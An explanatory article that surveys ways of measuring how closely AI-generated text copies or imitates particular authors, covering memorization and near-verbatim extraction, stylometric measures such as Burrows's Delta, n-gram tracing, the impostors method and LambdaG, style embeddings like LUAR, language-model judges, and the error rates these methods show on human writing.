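# Measuring how closely AI-generated text imitates particular authors or sources

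## What it means for generated text to imitate an author or a source

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, and its output sometimes resembles one author's work so closely that people ask whether the model copied it. Attempts to measure the resemblance draw on two traditions, stylometry and text matching. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and it developed around disputed authorship. Researchers use it to judge, for example, whether the same person wrote two letters (authorship verification) or which of several candidates wrote an anonymous one (authorship attribution). Text matching finds passages that two documents share. Researchers now use it to study memorization, in which a model stores a piece of its training text in some form and may reproduce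 it.

People use "imitation" for what both traditions measure, but a page copied from a novel has little in common with a new page written in the novelist's style. A score that rises sharply for one may barely change for the other.

### Four kinds of closeness

Suppose that a novel by an invented writer contains these 27 words:

> The ferry was late again. Marta counted her coins twice, put them back in the tin, and told the boy that the sea kept its own hours.

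A model's output could come close to them in any of these ways:

| Kind of closeness | Output | Measures that respond |
|---|---|---|
| The same words | The ferry was late again. Marta counted her coins twice, put them back in the tin, and told the boy that the sea kept its own hours. | Longest shared run of words |
| Nearly the same words (near-verbatim copying) | The ferry was late again. Marta counted the coins twice, put them back in her tin, and told the boy the sea kept its own hours. | Number of edits between the texts |
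| The same plot or characters in new words (non-literal copying) | Still no boat. For the second time that morning Marta went through her savings, shut them away in their box, and explained to the child that nobody could hurry the water. | Lists of shared events and names; similarity of meaning |
| The same manner with new content | The baker was out of bread. Ilse read the sign once, folded her list into her sleeve, and told the dog that ovens had their own opinions. | Counts of common words; style embeddings |

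Exact copying is easy to measure, since a program only has to find the longest run of words that both texts share. The second output's longest shared run is only seven words, though any reader would take the output for the same passage. Measures of near-verbatim copying therefore count edits. A standard one, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For the second output, this distance is three.

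The choice between exact and near matching can determine whether a test detects copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most likely continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so a test that checks only that continuation and requires an exact match would find no copying. But the model had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact words, and about a 36 percent chance of producing either those words or one of two close variants.

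The third output has no two consecutive words in common with the original, so a measure of wording would not detect the resemblance. For this reason, *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) scores wording separately from plot and characters. For wording it uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For plot, one model lists key events from a study guide to a novel, and a second model checks which of them appear in a generated story. *CopyBench* matches characters by name, so "Marta" would count.

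The resemblance that remains in the fourth output is harder to point to. The opening sentence is short and flat, a string of small actions follows, and the passage ends with a dry remark to a companion who cannot reply. The longest shared run of words is "and told the". Stylometric measures use habits like these, either by counting common words and punctuation or through a style embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts by the same author lie close together. They need far more than 27 words. Zeng and Nini (2026) tested such methods on Twitter posts in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, comparing 500 tokens of disputed text with 2,000 tokens of known writing.

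Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) point out in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* that two texts can recount the same events in entirely different styles, so that a comparison of meaning rates them as close but a comparison of style does not. They had a language model grade pairs of texts separately on writing style, narrative voice, character and plot, because in their view overlap counts and embeddings of meaning are poorly suited to style and structure.

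### Similarity and derivation

All these scores measure only how similar two texts are, and the output resembles the novel exactly as much as the novel resembles the output. Derivation has a direction, because it means that one text came from the other. Supporting a claim of derivation requires facts that neither text contains, such as whether the novel was in the training data or what the user typed. Strong similarity is evidence of derivation only to the extent that other explanations can be ruled out, and some of those explanations are quite ordinary.

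Stock phrasing is the most common reason that generated text matches a source without copying it. Many people could independently write "The ferry was late again", but few would write "the sea kept its own hours". In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next ten tokens. It matched for 7.54 percent of passages from the training data and about 1.8 percent of comparable passages that the model had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary predictability. Chance matches become rarer as the matching run gets longer, so researchers usually require about 50 tokens before they infer memorization.

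Human writers also repeat familiar phrases, so their text is an imperfect baseline for measuring copying. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the share of a model's output made up of 50-character strings (eight or nine words) that already existed in a large reference collection. These strings included both rare memorized text and common idioms. The human-written film reviews used for comparison also overlapped with the collection, in some cases apparently because the reviewers had plagiarized. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of machine-written fiction, counted only overlap beyond the level found between mismatched human stories. It flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons (0.7 percent) and did not treat a flag as proof that a model had seen a story.

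Shared genre creates similarities on a larger scale than shared phrases do. A story about a poor family waiting for a boat will tend to include coins, weather and a restless child, whoever writes it. Scharrenberg and Sun found something similar when they scored Llama 3.2 models against historical Dutch literary works before training the models on those works. The instruction-tuned versions already showed a noticeable stylistic similarity. Unless some of the books had been in the earlier training data, that similarity came from general literary convention or from leniency in the grading model, and any increase after training has to be compared with it.

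Finally, the words in the output may have come from the prompt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the example of a prompt that quotes the first sentence of a *Harry Potter* book and tells a chatbot to repeat it, which the chatbot does. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran that kind of instruction on 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, the model repeated both at the same rate.

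Subtler leaks are harder to rule out. A prompt might ask for a scene in which "the ferry is delayed, Marta counts the coins, and she tells the boy about the sea's hours". A capable model could well write "told the boy that the sea", a six-word sequence from the novel, even if the novel was not in its training data.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave models detailed summaries of book excerpts and asked them to write the excerpts out. It reported that the matching fragments, pooled over many attempts, covered up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper objects that the measure counts matches of only five words, which a model can assemble from a summary or produce by chance. Across the study's 73,170 pairings of excerpt and model, the overlap between summary and source had almost no correlation with the length of the longest verbatim match. This suggests that the summaries do not explain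 the long matches, which Cooper accepts as genuine reproduction, but it does not address the five-word ones. For those, Cooper asks for a negative control that applies the same measure to text the model cannot have seen, such as books published after its training ended, to learn how often the measure reports copying by mistake.

### From training or from the prompt

Generated text that actually derives from an author's work does so in one of two ways. The work may have been in the training data, either in the general collection the model first learned from or in a set chosen for later fine-tuning (further training), such as one writer's complete works. Or the user may have pasted samples into the prompt and asked for more of the same, which does not change the model.

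The two routes leave different evidence. When the prompt contains samples, anyone who has the prompt can compare them with the output. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read a novel directly from those. Researchers instead use extraction, which means getting the model to output training text that it has memorized. Successful extraction indicates that a text was in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues stress that a failed extraction does not show that the text was absent, because models do not memorize everything and extraction does not recover everything they have memorized.

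How a model can imitate an author depends a good deal on who the author is. Zeng and Nini note that the works of famous writers may already be in a model's training data, so a good imitation of one of them may rely little on the samples in the prompt. Private individuals, who matter more in criminal cases, usually have no such body of work in the training data, so an impersonator has to work from their old emails or messages.

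Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to make a model imitate an author. Models and graduates of leading creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers then chose which of two passages was truer to the author, without knowing the source of either. When the models had only instructions and samples, the experts strongly favoured the human writers, with an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the humans. After fine-tuning on an author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 8.16, and the study's statistical model estimated a 74 percent chance that an expert would choose the machine's passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal among expert readers.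 The prompted models had probably already learned from some of these books, so the comparison is not strictly between training and no training, but it does show that a model can learn a style from training and apply it to new content.

A different problem with putting writing samples in the prompt is that the model may copy them. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models available in January 2026 to write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, then scored the results with LUAR, a widely used style embedding model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed as the target author in 32.5 percent of its reviews, and no other model passed in more than 2.5 percent. But copying explained a large part of Gemini's higher score. Under each of two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples,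 while a comparison of each reviewer's own texts with one another found 58.

### Thresholds and the two errors

Saying that a text "passed as the target author" implies a threshold, a score that someone has chosen as the dividing line between "same source" and "different source". Gupta and Ishihara compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person with 2,144 pairs by different people and found that an embedding distance of 0.2648 best separated the two groups. Same-author pairs were 0.1967 apart on average and different-author pairs 0.3713, but the groups overlapped, so any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false match attributes a text to an author or source it did not come from, and a missed match rejects the true author or source. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would produce fewer false matches but miss a large share of genuine pairs.

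Some thresholds control only the rate of false matches. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of defences against copying, measures reworded content by similarity of meaning, where a higher score means a closer match. Unrelated passages scored about 0.33 on average, and the paper sets its cutoff at 0.625, just over three standard deviations higher. This cutoff should produce one false match in a thousand, but the rate was as high as four in a thousand on the data used to set it. The rate could well be higher still among novels of the same genre, which resemble each other more than unrelated passages do. The paper calls a score above the cutoff an indicator, not a legal finding.

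Whether a false match or a missed match is worse depends on the use. For research on memorization, Cooper reports the standard view that calling something memorized when it is not does far more harm than missing true cases. That priority suits a published claim. A developer who checks before release whether a model gives out private records has more to fear from a missed match, because each one leaves a leak unfixed.

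An impersonator wants a false match. Zeng and Nini distinguish impersonation from obfuscation, in which writers hide their own style and hope for a missed match. They describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and for almost three years sent her family and friends emails in her name. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose, whereas simply counting them would have favoured the forgery. False matches can also attribute words to living people who never wrote them. Missed matches do harm too, because they help people who wrote threats deny it. Forensic analysts therefore often prefer a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspected author wrote the text than if someone else did) to a yes-or-no verdict.

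In disputes over origin, including copyright claims, each type of error harms a different party. A missed match leaves a novelist without a remedy, and a measure of shared wording will always miss a retelling like the one in the table. A false match leads to an accusation of copying that never happened. The false match is the more serious error when the score serves as proof, because the accuser ordinarily has to make the case, and proving derivation does not settle whether the copying was unlawful. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) adds that a successful extraction may depend heavily on what the user already knew and typed. Cooper went public with his criticism after prospective plaintiffs wrote to him, hoping to cite the disputed coverage figures in court.

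## How writing style is turned into a score

A style score uses only a small part of the information in a text. Some measures use the frequencies of common words, others use short strings of characters, and a neural network may use patterns that nobody can name. This choice determines whether a reader can trace the score back to words in the text, which is important when someone disputes it.

### Burrows's Delta

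The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002, and it remains one of the most widely used measures in stylometry. It is based on the assumption that people use very common words at fairly steady rates without thinking about it. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) gives articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions as the typical examples. These function words carry little meaning of their own, so writers need them whatever they are writing.

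To calculate Delta, an analyst lists the most frequent words in a reference collection of texts by many authors. For each word the analyst finds the mean frequency in that collection and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies from text to text. A word's frequency in any one text can then become a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the mean. Delta is the average gap between two sets of z-scores, ignoring sign:

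z = (frequency in the text − mean frequency) ÷ standard deviation

Delta = sum over all n words of |z in the text − z in the author's writing| ÷ n

This example uses three words to show the arithmetic, though real studies usually count hundreds. Frequencies are percentages of all words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Author | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
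| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 (−1.0) | 5.5 (−0.5) | 6.5 (+0.5) |
| and | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 (+2.0) | 3.75 (+1.5) | 2.5 (−1.0) |
| of | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 (−1.0) | 2.75 (−0.5) | 3.25 (+0.5) |

Text A differs from the author by 0.5 on every word, so its Delta is 0.5. Text B differs by 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, which average to a Delta of 2.0, so Text A is the closer match.

The standard deviation largely determines how much a difference in word frequency counts. Text A's frequency of "the" differs from the author's by half a percentage point and its frequency of "and" by a quarter of a point, but both words contribute 0.5 because "and" normally varies half as much. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the means cancel when one z-score is subtracted from another, leaving the difference in frequency divided by the standard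 deviation. The reference collection therefore affects Delta only through the choice of words and their standard deviations. Raw frequencies are generally ineffective for telling authors apart.

Delta is easy to break down by word. Pronin and Kazartsev calculate how much each word adds to the total, and in the example "and" accounts for half of text B's distance. An analyst can then check how the author uses "and" in the text. Delta ignores word order, however, so shuffling every word of text A would leave its Delta at 0.5. That figure also means nothing by itself, since a different word list or reference collection would give a different one.

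In attribution, the usual rule is to pick the nearest candidate. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) compares the novel with each author in a set and takes the one at the smallest distance as the most likely writer. The rule always produces a name, even if the real author is missing from the set.

A popular variant, Cosine Delta, changes the last step. It treats each set of z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

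cosine distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

Cosine Delta is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions, as the arrows for text B and the author do. Suppose a parodist doubles all the author's departures from the norm and writes "the", "and" and "of" at 4.0, 5.0 and 2.0 per cent. Ordinary Delta gives the parody a distance of 1.33, much larger than text A's. Cosine Delta gives it 0, a perfect match, because it compares only direction. Pronin and Kazartsev report that comparisons have found no variant of Delta to be best across all languages and collections. For judging imitations, the choice between ordinary and Cosine Delta depends on whether exaggeration should count against the imitator.

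### N-gram tracing

Word frequencies are unreliable in very short texts. The Bixby Letter, a condolence letter that Abraham Lincoln signed in 1864, has only 139 words, so one extra "of" changes that word's frequency by 0.7 percentage points. Some historians credit the letter to Lincoln's secretary John Hay. In *Attributing the Bixby Letter using n-gram tracing*, Grieve, Chiang and colleagues developed a method that records only whether a short sequence of words or characters occurs, not how often, and attributed the letter to Hay.

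The sequences, called n-grams, can be words or characters. In the version that Zeng and Nini used to test impersonations, a program collects every distinct string of nine characters in the disputed text, counting spaces, and does the same for the author's known writing. It then compares the two sets with the Simpson coefficient:

Simpson coefficient = strings found in both sets ÷ strings in the smaller set

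The phrases "told the boy" and "told the dog" each contain four nine-character strings. They share only one, "told the" with its final space, so the coefficient is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

Dividing by the smaller set keeps a large body of known writing from lowering the score of a short disputed text. But the larger that body is, the more likely it is to contain any given string, so a candidate who left behind many more letters than the others has an advantage unless the analyst makes the samples similar in size.

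Strings of characters also reflect subject matter. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the four characters "f th", which occur in "if the" and "of the" but also in "grief therapy". Two people who both write about grief therapy would look more alike in style than they are. Zeng and Nini therefore first ran a program called POSNoise, which replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a label for their part of speech and keeps function words and punctuation. "If they actually censor anything is another question" becomes, in effect, "If they ADVERB VERB anything is another NOUN".

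Readers can check an n-gram tracing score by taking the list of shared strings and searching for them in both texts. The score doesn't account for how unusual those strings are, so a sequence that nearly every English speaker uses counts as much as one that only a single writer uses.

### The impostors method

Comparing a text with other writers' work can show whether its resemblance to one author is unusual. In *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, Koppel and Winter (2014) collected texts by other writers, which they called impostors, and tested whether the disputed text was consistently closer to the suspected author's writing than to any of them.

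In each round, a program picks a random subset of features, which the original method drew from the most frequent four-character strings. Using only those features, it measures how similar the disputed text is to the suspected author's known writing and to each impostor text, and records whether the suspected author's writing is the closest match. The score is the share of rounds in which it is, so 93 rounds out of 100 gives 0.93. Random subsets help because a text can resemble the wrong person's writing on a handful of features by chance. Such a resemblance tends to disappear when some of the features are left out, while a real one should remain.

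A later version that Zeng and Nini tested favours the impostors who write most like the suspected author, which makes the competition harder, and considers the author's rank as well as outright wins. It uses 25 rounds, 300 features and 100 impostors. The stylometry package stylo also includes a version, and Computational Stylistics' *Authorship verification with the package 'stylo'* describes its use on disputed writings of Julius Caesar.

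The results depend heavily on the choice of impostor texts. If the disputed text is a chat message and the impostor texts are business emails, the suspected author's chat messages will probably be the closest match no matter who wrote the disputed one. Nini and colleagues cite tests on chat logs in which accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.54, close to guessing, when emails or academic articles replaced other chat logs as impostors. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) notes that suitable texts may be hard to find for some genres and topics, and that impostor texts must not come from the people being compared.

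The impostors are people writing in their own style, so beating them shows that a text is closer to the author than ordinary writing of the same kind. A good imitation by a language model would also pass this test. Distinguishing it from the author's own writing would require including other imitations of the same author among the impostors.

A reader of the score can check the impostor texts and see which came closest. It is much harder to work out why a text won, because the result depends on small differences across thousands of character strings. A second run may also give a slightly different answer because the draws are random.

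### LambdaG

Nini and colleagues' LambdaG method also uses other writers for comparison, but it analyzes word order. It is based on a theory from cognitive linguistics that people store much of their grammar as ready-made sequences, strengthened by habit, and that each person has a different set. One academic may habitually write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that".

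The method begins by running every text through POSNoise, so that mainly grammar remains. It then builds a grammar model of the suspected author, a simple statistical model that estimates how probable each word, label or punctuation mark is after the ones before it in the sentence, up to nine of them. Next it builds 100 reference models from sentences by other people, each time drawing as many sentences as the author's sample contains. Finally it goes through the disputed text item by item and compares the probabilities:

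λG = sum over all items of the average, across the reference models, of log (probability under the author's model ÷ probability under the reference model)

Suppose the author's model gives "that" a probability of 0.20 at one point in a sentence, and every reference model gives it 0.05. The ratio is 4, so the score rises by its natural logarithm, 1.39. If the next item has a probability of 0.02 under the author's model and 0.04 under the reference models, the score falls by 0.69. A sequence that everyone uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing, because all the models give it about the same probability. This corrects the weakness of n-gram tracing, which gives common and rare sequences the same weight.

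The sum resembles a log-likelihood ratio, but it is badly scaled and zero does not mark the neutral point. Nini and colleagues correct this by calibration. They score pairs of texts whose authorship they know, then fit a curve that converts each score into a proper log-likelihood ratio. After calibration, a value above zero means the evidence favours the suspected author. On emails from the energy company Enron, calibration reduced the error from 3.63 to 0.43, on a measure where 0 is perfect and 1 means the ratios give no useful information. Treating a raw score as a likelihood ratio could therefore be badly misleading. Calibration also applies to methods other than LambdaG, and Zeng and Nini used it with all six methods they tested.

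Because the score is a sum, an analyst can colour each item of the disputed text by its contribution and rank the sentences. The passages that contribute most are often dull ones, such as "enough to be ADVERB VERB", which a human reader looking for a distinctive style would overlook. Nini and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people can be identified by their grammar much as they can by their gait, though they accept that nobody can know whether a given sequence is stored as a unit in the writer's mind. The score can be checked without settling that question. The reference collection is harder to judge, since a different set of writers would change every ratio.

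### Style embeddings

A style embedding model learns from examples which features matter, whereas Delta and LambdaG need someone to choose them in advance. One such model, LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), was trained on the Reddit Million User Dataset, which holds more than 300 million comments by a million users. According to Nini and colleagues, LUAR divides a document into 16 equal segments, takes 32 consecutive tokens at random from each, and combines what it extracts from them into a list of 512 numbers.

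The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by comparison. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains that texts by the same author serve as positive examples and texts by different authors as negative ones. Training adjusts the model so that the positives move closer together relative to the negatives. A simple version of the penalty is the one that Nini and colleagues used when they trained LUAR further on their own data:

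penalty for a same-author pair = distance between the two texts

penalty for a different-author pair = 2 − distance, or 0 if the distance is more than 2

If two texts lie 0.5 apart, the penalty is 0.5 when one person wrote both and 1.5 when two people did. Adjusting the model to reduce this penalty over many pairs gives it a general sense of which texts belong together, so it can compare authors who were not in its training data. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) describes a similar model, STAR, which was trained on a wider mixture of text from Twitter, Reddit, blogs and out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg.

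To compare two texts, the user runs both through the model and takes the cosine distance between the two resulting lists of numbers, the same calculation as in Cosine Delta. Thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. Gupta and Ishihara used 0.2648 for the version of LUAR trained on the million-user dataset. On the same Amazon reviews, the best threshold was 0.1998 for a version trained on other Reddit data and 0.1960 for STAR. If each model put two reviews 0.22 apart, they would be attributed to the same author under the first threshold but not under the other two. A reported LUAR distance of 0.22 is therefore hard to interpret without the model version and threshold.

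No one knows what the 512 numbers stand for. No single number corresponds to a fondness for semicolons or short sentences, and the distance cannot be split into contributions from individual words, as Delta can. The numbers may also reflect more than style. People on Reddit tend to return to the same subjects, so a model can reduce its penalty partly by recognizing topics. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) says that training on a varied set of authors encourages the model to rely on stable features such as style, but that separating style completely from topic may not be possible.

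Several later models are trained in ways meant to separate style from subject. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose different-author examples come from the same online conversation, so that it cannot tell authors apart by subject. Another learns from near-exact paraphrases that differ in one of 40 chosen features of style. These designs limit what the model can exploit, but users still have to infer from tests what it learned.

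Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may partly be detecting machine writing in general. If so, a large distance between an author's writing and an AI imitation might mean only that the imitation reads like a chatbot, and would be a poor measure of how well it captured that author's habits.

Some style models report a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to mistake for a probability. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) started from general-purpose embedding models, which are built to compare meaning. In one of these models, passages by the same novelist had an average similarity of 0.720 and passages by different novelists 0.664, too close to be of much use for telling novelists apart. After contrastive training, the averages were 0.679 and 0.273.

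The trained judge learned its scale from labels the researchers constructed. They labelled pairs of original passages 1 if the passages came from two books by one author and 0 if they came from different authors. To fill in the range between, they removed a share of the sentences from passages, had a language model write replacements, and set the label by a formula based on the share removed. Two passages by the same author, each with 30 per cent of its sentences replaced, received 0.7. A score of 0.7 from this judge therefore means that a pair resembles others with that label, not that there is a 70 per cent chance of common authorship.

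### How well a language model predicts a text

A language model can measure style without a list of features, because it assigns a probability to every token it reads. A text that follows habits the model has learned will get higher probabilities than one that does not. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-type model for each of eight novelists, among them Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. They trained each model on 643,041 tokens of its author's books, holding one book back, and then measured each model's loss on the held-back books. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each next token, so lower loss means better prediction.

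Training stopped when each model's loss on its training text reached 3.0, which corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Using the same stopping point made the models comparable. In all ten repetitions, each book held back from training had its lowest loss under the model trained on its own author.

The researchers then tested the fifteenth book in the *Oz* series, whose authorship is disputed. It first appeared under the name of the series' creator, L. Frank Baum, but scholars now widely credit Ruth Plumly Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's *Oz* books predicted it better than the one trained on Baum's. To check whether the models had only learned the contents of particular *Oz* books, the researchers also tested them on a book by each writer set outside Oz. Both times, the model trained on that writer's work predicted the book better.

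Stropkay and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which takes more work than adapting an existing model but removes an important source of error. A model that had already been trained on the held-back book might predict it well from memory, in which case the low loss would measure memorization instead of style. However, the method needs several books by each author, so it would be useless for a few dozen emails.

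The researchers could not tell from the loss alone which habits made a text predictable, so they retrained the models on altered books. The models reliably learned the patterns of five of the eight authors from function words alone, six from content words alone, and three from part-of-speech labels alone. Models trained on the full text did better than any of these, so the original loss depends on both vocabulary and grammar. By contrast, Nini and colleagues found that removing content words improved LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve of their collections. The difference may come from the texts. Austen and Melville write about very different worlds, so their vocabulary helps to separate them, whereas the vocabulary in many forensic collections mostly reflects the topic.

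Miralles-González and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method takes a large general-purpose model and measures how much one example of an author's writing helps it to predict another text. First, a model rewrites both texts in a neutral style. "Told the boy that the sea kept its own hours" might become "told the boy that nobody could change the tides". The scoring model then receives the neutral and original versions of the first text, followed by the neutral version of the second, and the method records the probability it gives to the second text's original wording:

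score = average log-probability of text 2, given its neutral version and both versions of text 1

The neutral version already supplies the content, so any help from the first text should come mainly from its style. If that text shows the same writer turning a plain statement into a dry remark, "kept its own hours" becomes a little less surprising.

Attribution means choosing the candidate whose examples most help the model predict the text. Verification is harder, because some texts are easier to predict than others whoever wrote them. One remedy is to subtract the score the text gets with no example. If the average log-probability is −2.1 without an example and −1.8 with one, the gain of 0.3 means that the example made each token about 35 per cent more probable on average. Miralles-González and colleagues found that this subtraction still favours short texts, since an example helps most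 with the first few tokens. Their other remedy is to compare the score with those obtained using examples by different writers, drawn from the same kind of source as the disputed text. They concede that such examples would not be available in real cases.

A user can read the neutral versions and see the probability of every token, which an embedding doesn't allow. The weak point is the rewriting. If the neutral version keeps one of the author's odd phrases, the model will predict that phrase from the paraphrase, and the score will no longer reflect style alone. Neutral style also has no firm definition, though Miralles-González and colleagues found that asking for a paraphrase worked about as well. Famous texts are another problem because a model that has memorized a passage will predict it confidently whatever example comes first, so there may be little difference to measure.

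### A language model as judge

The simplest method is to show a language model two texts and ask whether the same person wrote them. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a more careful version to grade generated blog posts. A model reads an author's real posts and writes five yes-or-no questions about their style, which might include whether the author addresses the reader directly. It then answers the questions for a generated post. The share of yes answers is the trait match rate, so a post that shows four of the five traits scores 0.8. In a separate request, the model judges whether the same author could plausibly have written the post.

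Keeping the requests separate prevents the answers about traits from influencing the overall verdict. The judge also comes from a different model family than the model that wrote the posts, which lowers the risk that it will favour its own style.

Liu and colleagues describe two other methods, one that leads a model step by step through stylistic cues and another that makes it write out its reasons in terms of punctuation and sentence structure. Their output is the easiest to read, because a person with no statistical training can check a reason like "uses dashes in place of commas" against the text. But Miralles-González and colleagues found that prompted judges performed poorly at verification, at least with models of moderate size.

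The model's written reasons may also have little to do with its verdict. It can describe an author's punctuation sensibly but base its conclusion on the subject matter, and the output wouldn't show this. The trait match rate is more transparent because its questions are fixed in advance, but like n-gram tracing, it doesn't account for how common the matching features are among other writers. Many bloggers, for example, address the reader directly and write short paragraphs. A rate of 0.8 is impressive if other bloggers average 0.2 on the same five questions but means little if they average 0.7, so the rate should be reported with results for other people's posts.

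## Error rates on human writing with known authors

A style score can support a claim about a generated text only if the measure works on human writing by known authors. Researchers usually test this by scoring pairs of texts, some written by the same person and others by two different people, and checking how well the scores separate the two groups.

### AUC and equal error rate

For any threshold, researchers can count both kinds of error:

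false match rate = different-author pairs that pass the threshold ÷ all different-author pairs

missed match rate = same-author pairs that fail the threshold ÷ all same-author pairs

A stricter threshold for deciding that two texts share an author lowers the rate of false matches between different authors but raises the rate of missed matches between texts by the same author. The equal error rate is the value at which the two rates meet. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

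Suppose a measure puts three same-author pairs at distances of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.31, and three different-author pairs at 0.25, 0.36 and 0.42. There are nine ways to match a same-author pair with a different-author pair. The same-author pair is closer in all but one (0.31 against 0.25), so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. A threshold of 0.28 rejects one of the three same-author pairs and accepts one of the three different-author pairs, so the equal error rate is 33 per cent.

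Neither number is enough for every use. Someone who can tolerate only one false match in a thousand needs to know how many true matches the measure still finds at that threshold, and two measures with the same AUC can differ a good deal on this.

### Amazon reviews

The LUAR threshold of 0.2648 comes from a test of six embedding models that Gupta and Ishihara ran ten times, each time drawing 2,144 pairs of each kind from reviews of about 700 words. These are the averages:

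| Model | AUC | Best threshold | Mean distance, same author | Mean distance, different authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (million-user Reddit data) | 0.961 | 0.265 | 0.197 | 0.371 |
| LUAR (other Reddit data) | 0.955 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.282 |
| STAR | 0.936 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| LUAR (million-user data, converted to another software format) | 0.890 | 0.396 | 0.330 | 0.478 |
| LUAR (other Reddit data, converted) | 0.890 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.482 |
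| Style-Embedding | 0.876 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.330 |

The best model put the same-author pair closer together than the different-author pair about 96 times in 100, and its AUC varied only from 0.957 to 0.967 between draws. The two groups of distances overlapped, with averages 2.46 standard deviations apart. If the distances in each group are normally distributed with similar spreads, that gap corresponds to an equal error rate of roughly 11 per cent.

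Average distances alone can mislead. Style-Embedding has the widest gap between its two averages but the lowest AUC, because its distances vary so much from pair to pair.

These were good conditions for a style measure because the reviews were fairly long and all of one genre. Topic gave the models little help, though, because no reviewer in the collection has two reviews in the same product category.

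Some people also write much more consistently than others. Among the 100 most consistent reviewers, a person's reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. A stranger's text 0.25 away from such a reviewer's work would still pass the threshold, although that is nearly twice the average distance between the reviewer's own reviews. The same threshold rejects genuine texts by erratic writers.

### The PAN competitions

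PAN, an annual series of competitions in digital text forensics, has supplied many of the field's standard tests. Its early attribution tasks, in 2011 and 2012, used corporate emails and fiction. Its 2020 and 2021 verification tasks used fan fiction, and the 2021 edition tested systems on authors and topics absent from the training data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Nguyen and colleagues that used a language model built for long inputs and reached an equal error rate of 4.8 per cent on the 2021 task.

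Ready-made measures did worse on the same material. Miralles-González and colleagues reran several of them in 2025 and reported F1, a score that combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found, where 1 is perfect. On the 2021 fan fiction, LUAR scored 0.75 and STAR 0.79. The researchers' own method, which measures how much one text helps a language model predict another, scored 0.84 with its largest model. The researchers set the thresholds for all three methods on 2,000 pairs from the competition's training data, and analysts working on real cases seldom have data that match so closely.

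The 2011 emails were much harder to attribute. Miralles-González and colleagues used each measure to pick the writer from a list of candidates, and none was right more than 24 per cent of the time. They describe the data as noisy, with faulty messages and candidate lists of uneven size, but real email archives often have the same problems.

### Short texts

The largest recent test is by Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*. They collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and tried 47 neural models and three simpler methods on them, without training any of the neural models for the task. The best equal error rate fell steadily as the texts got longer:

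| Length of text | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 6.0% |
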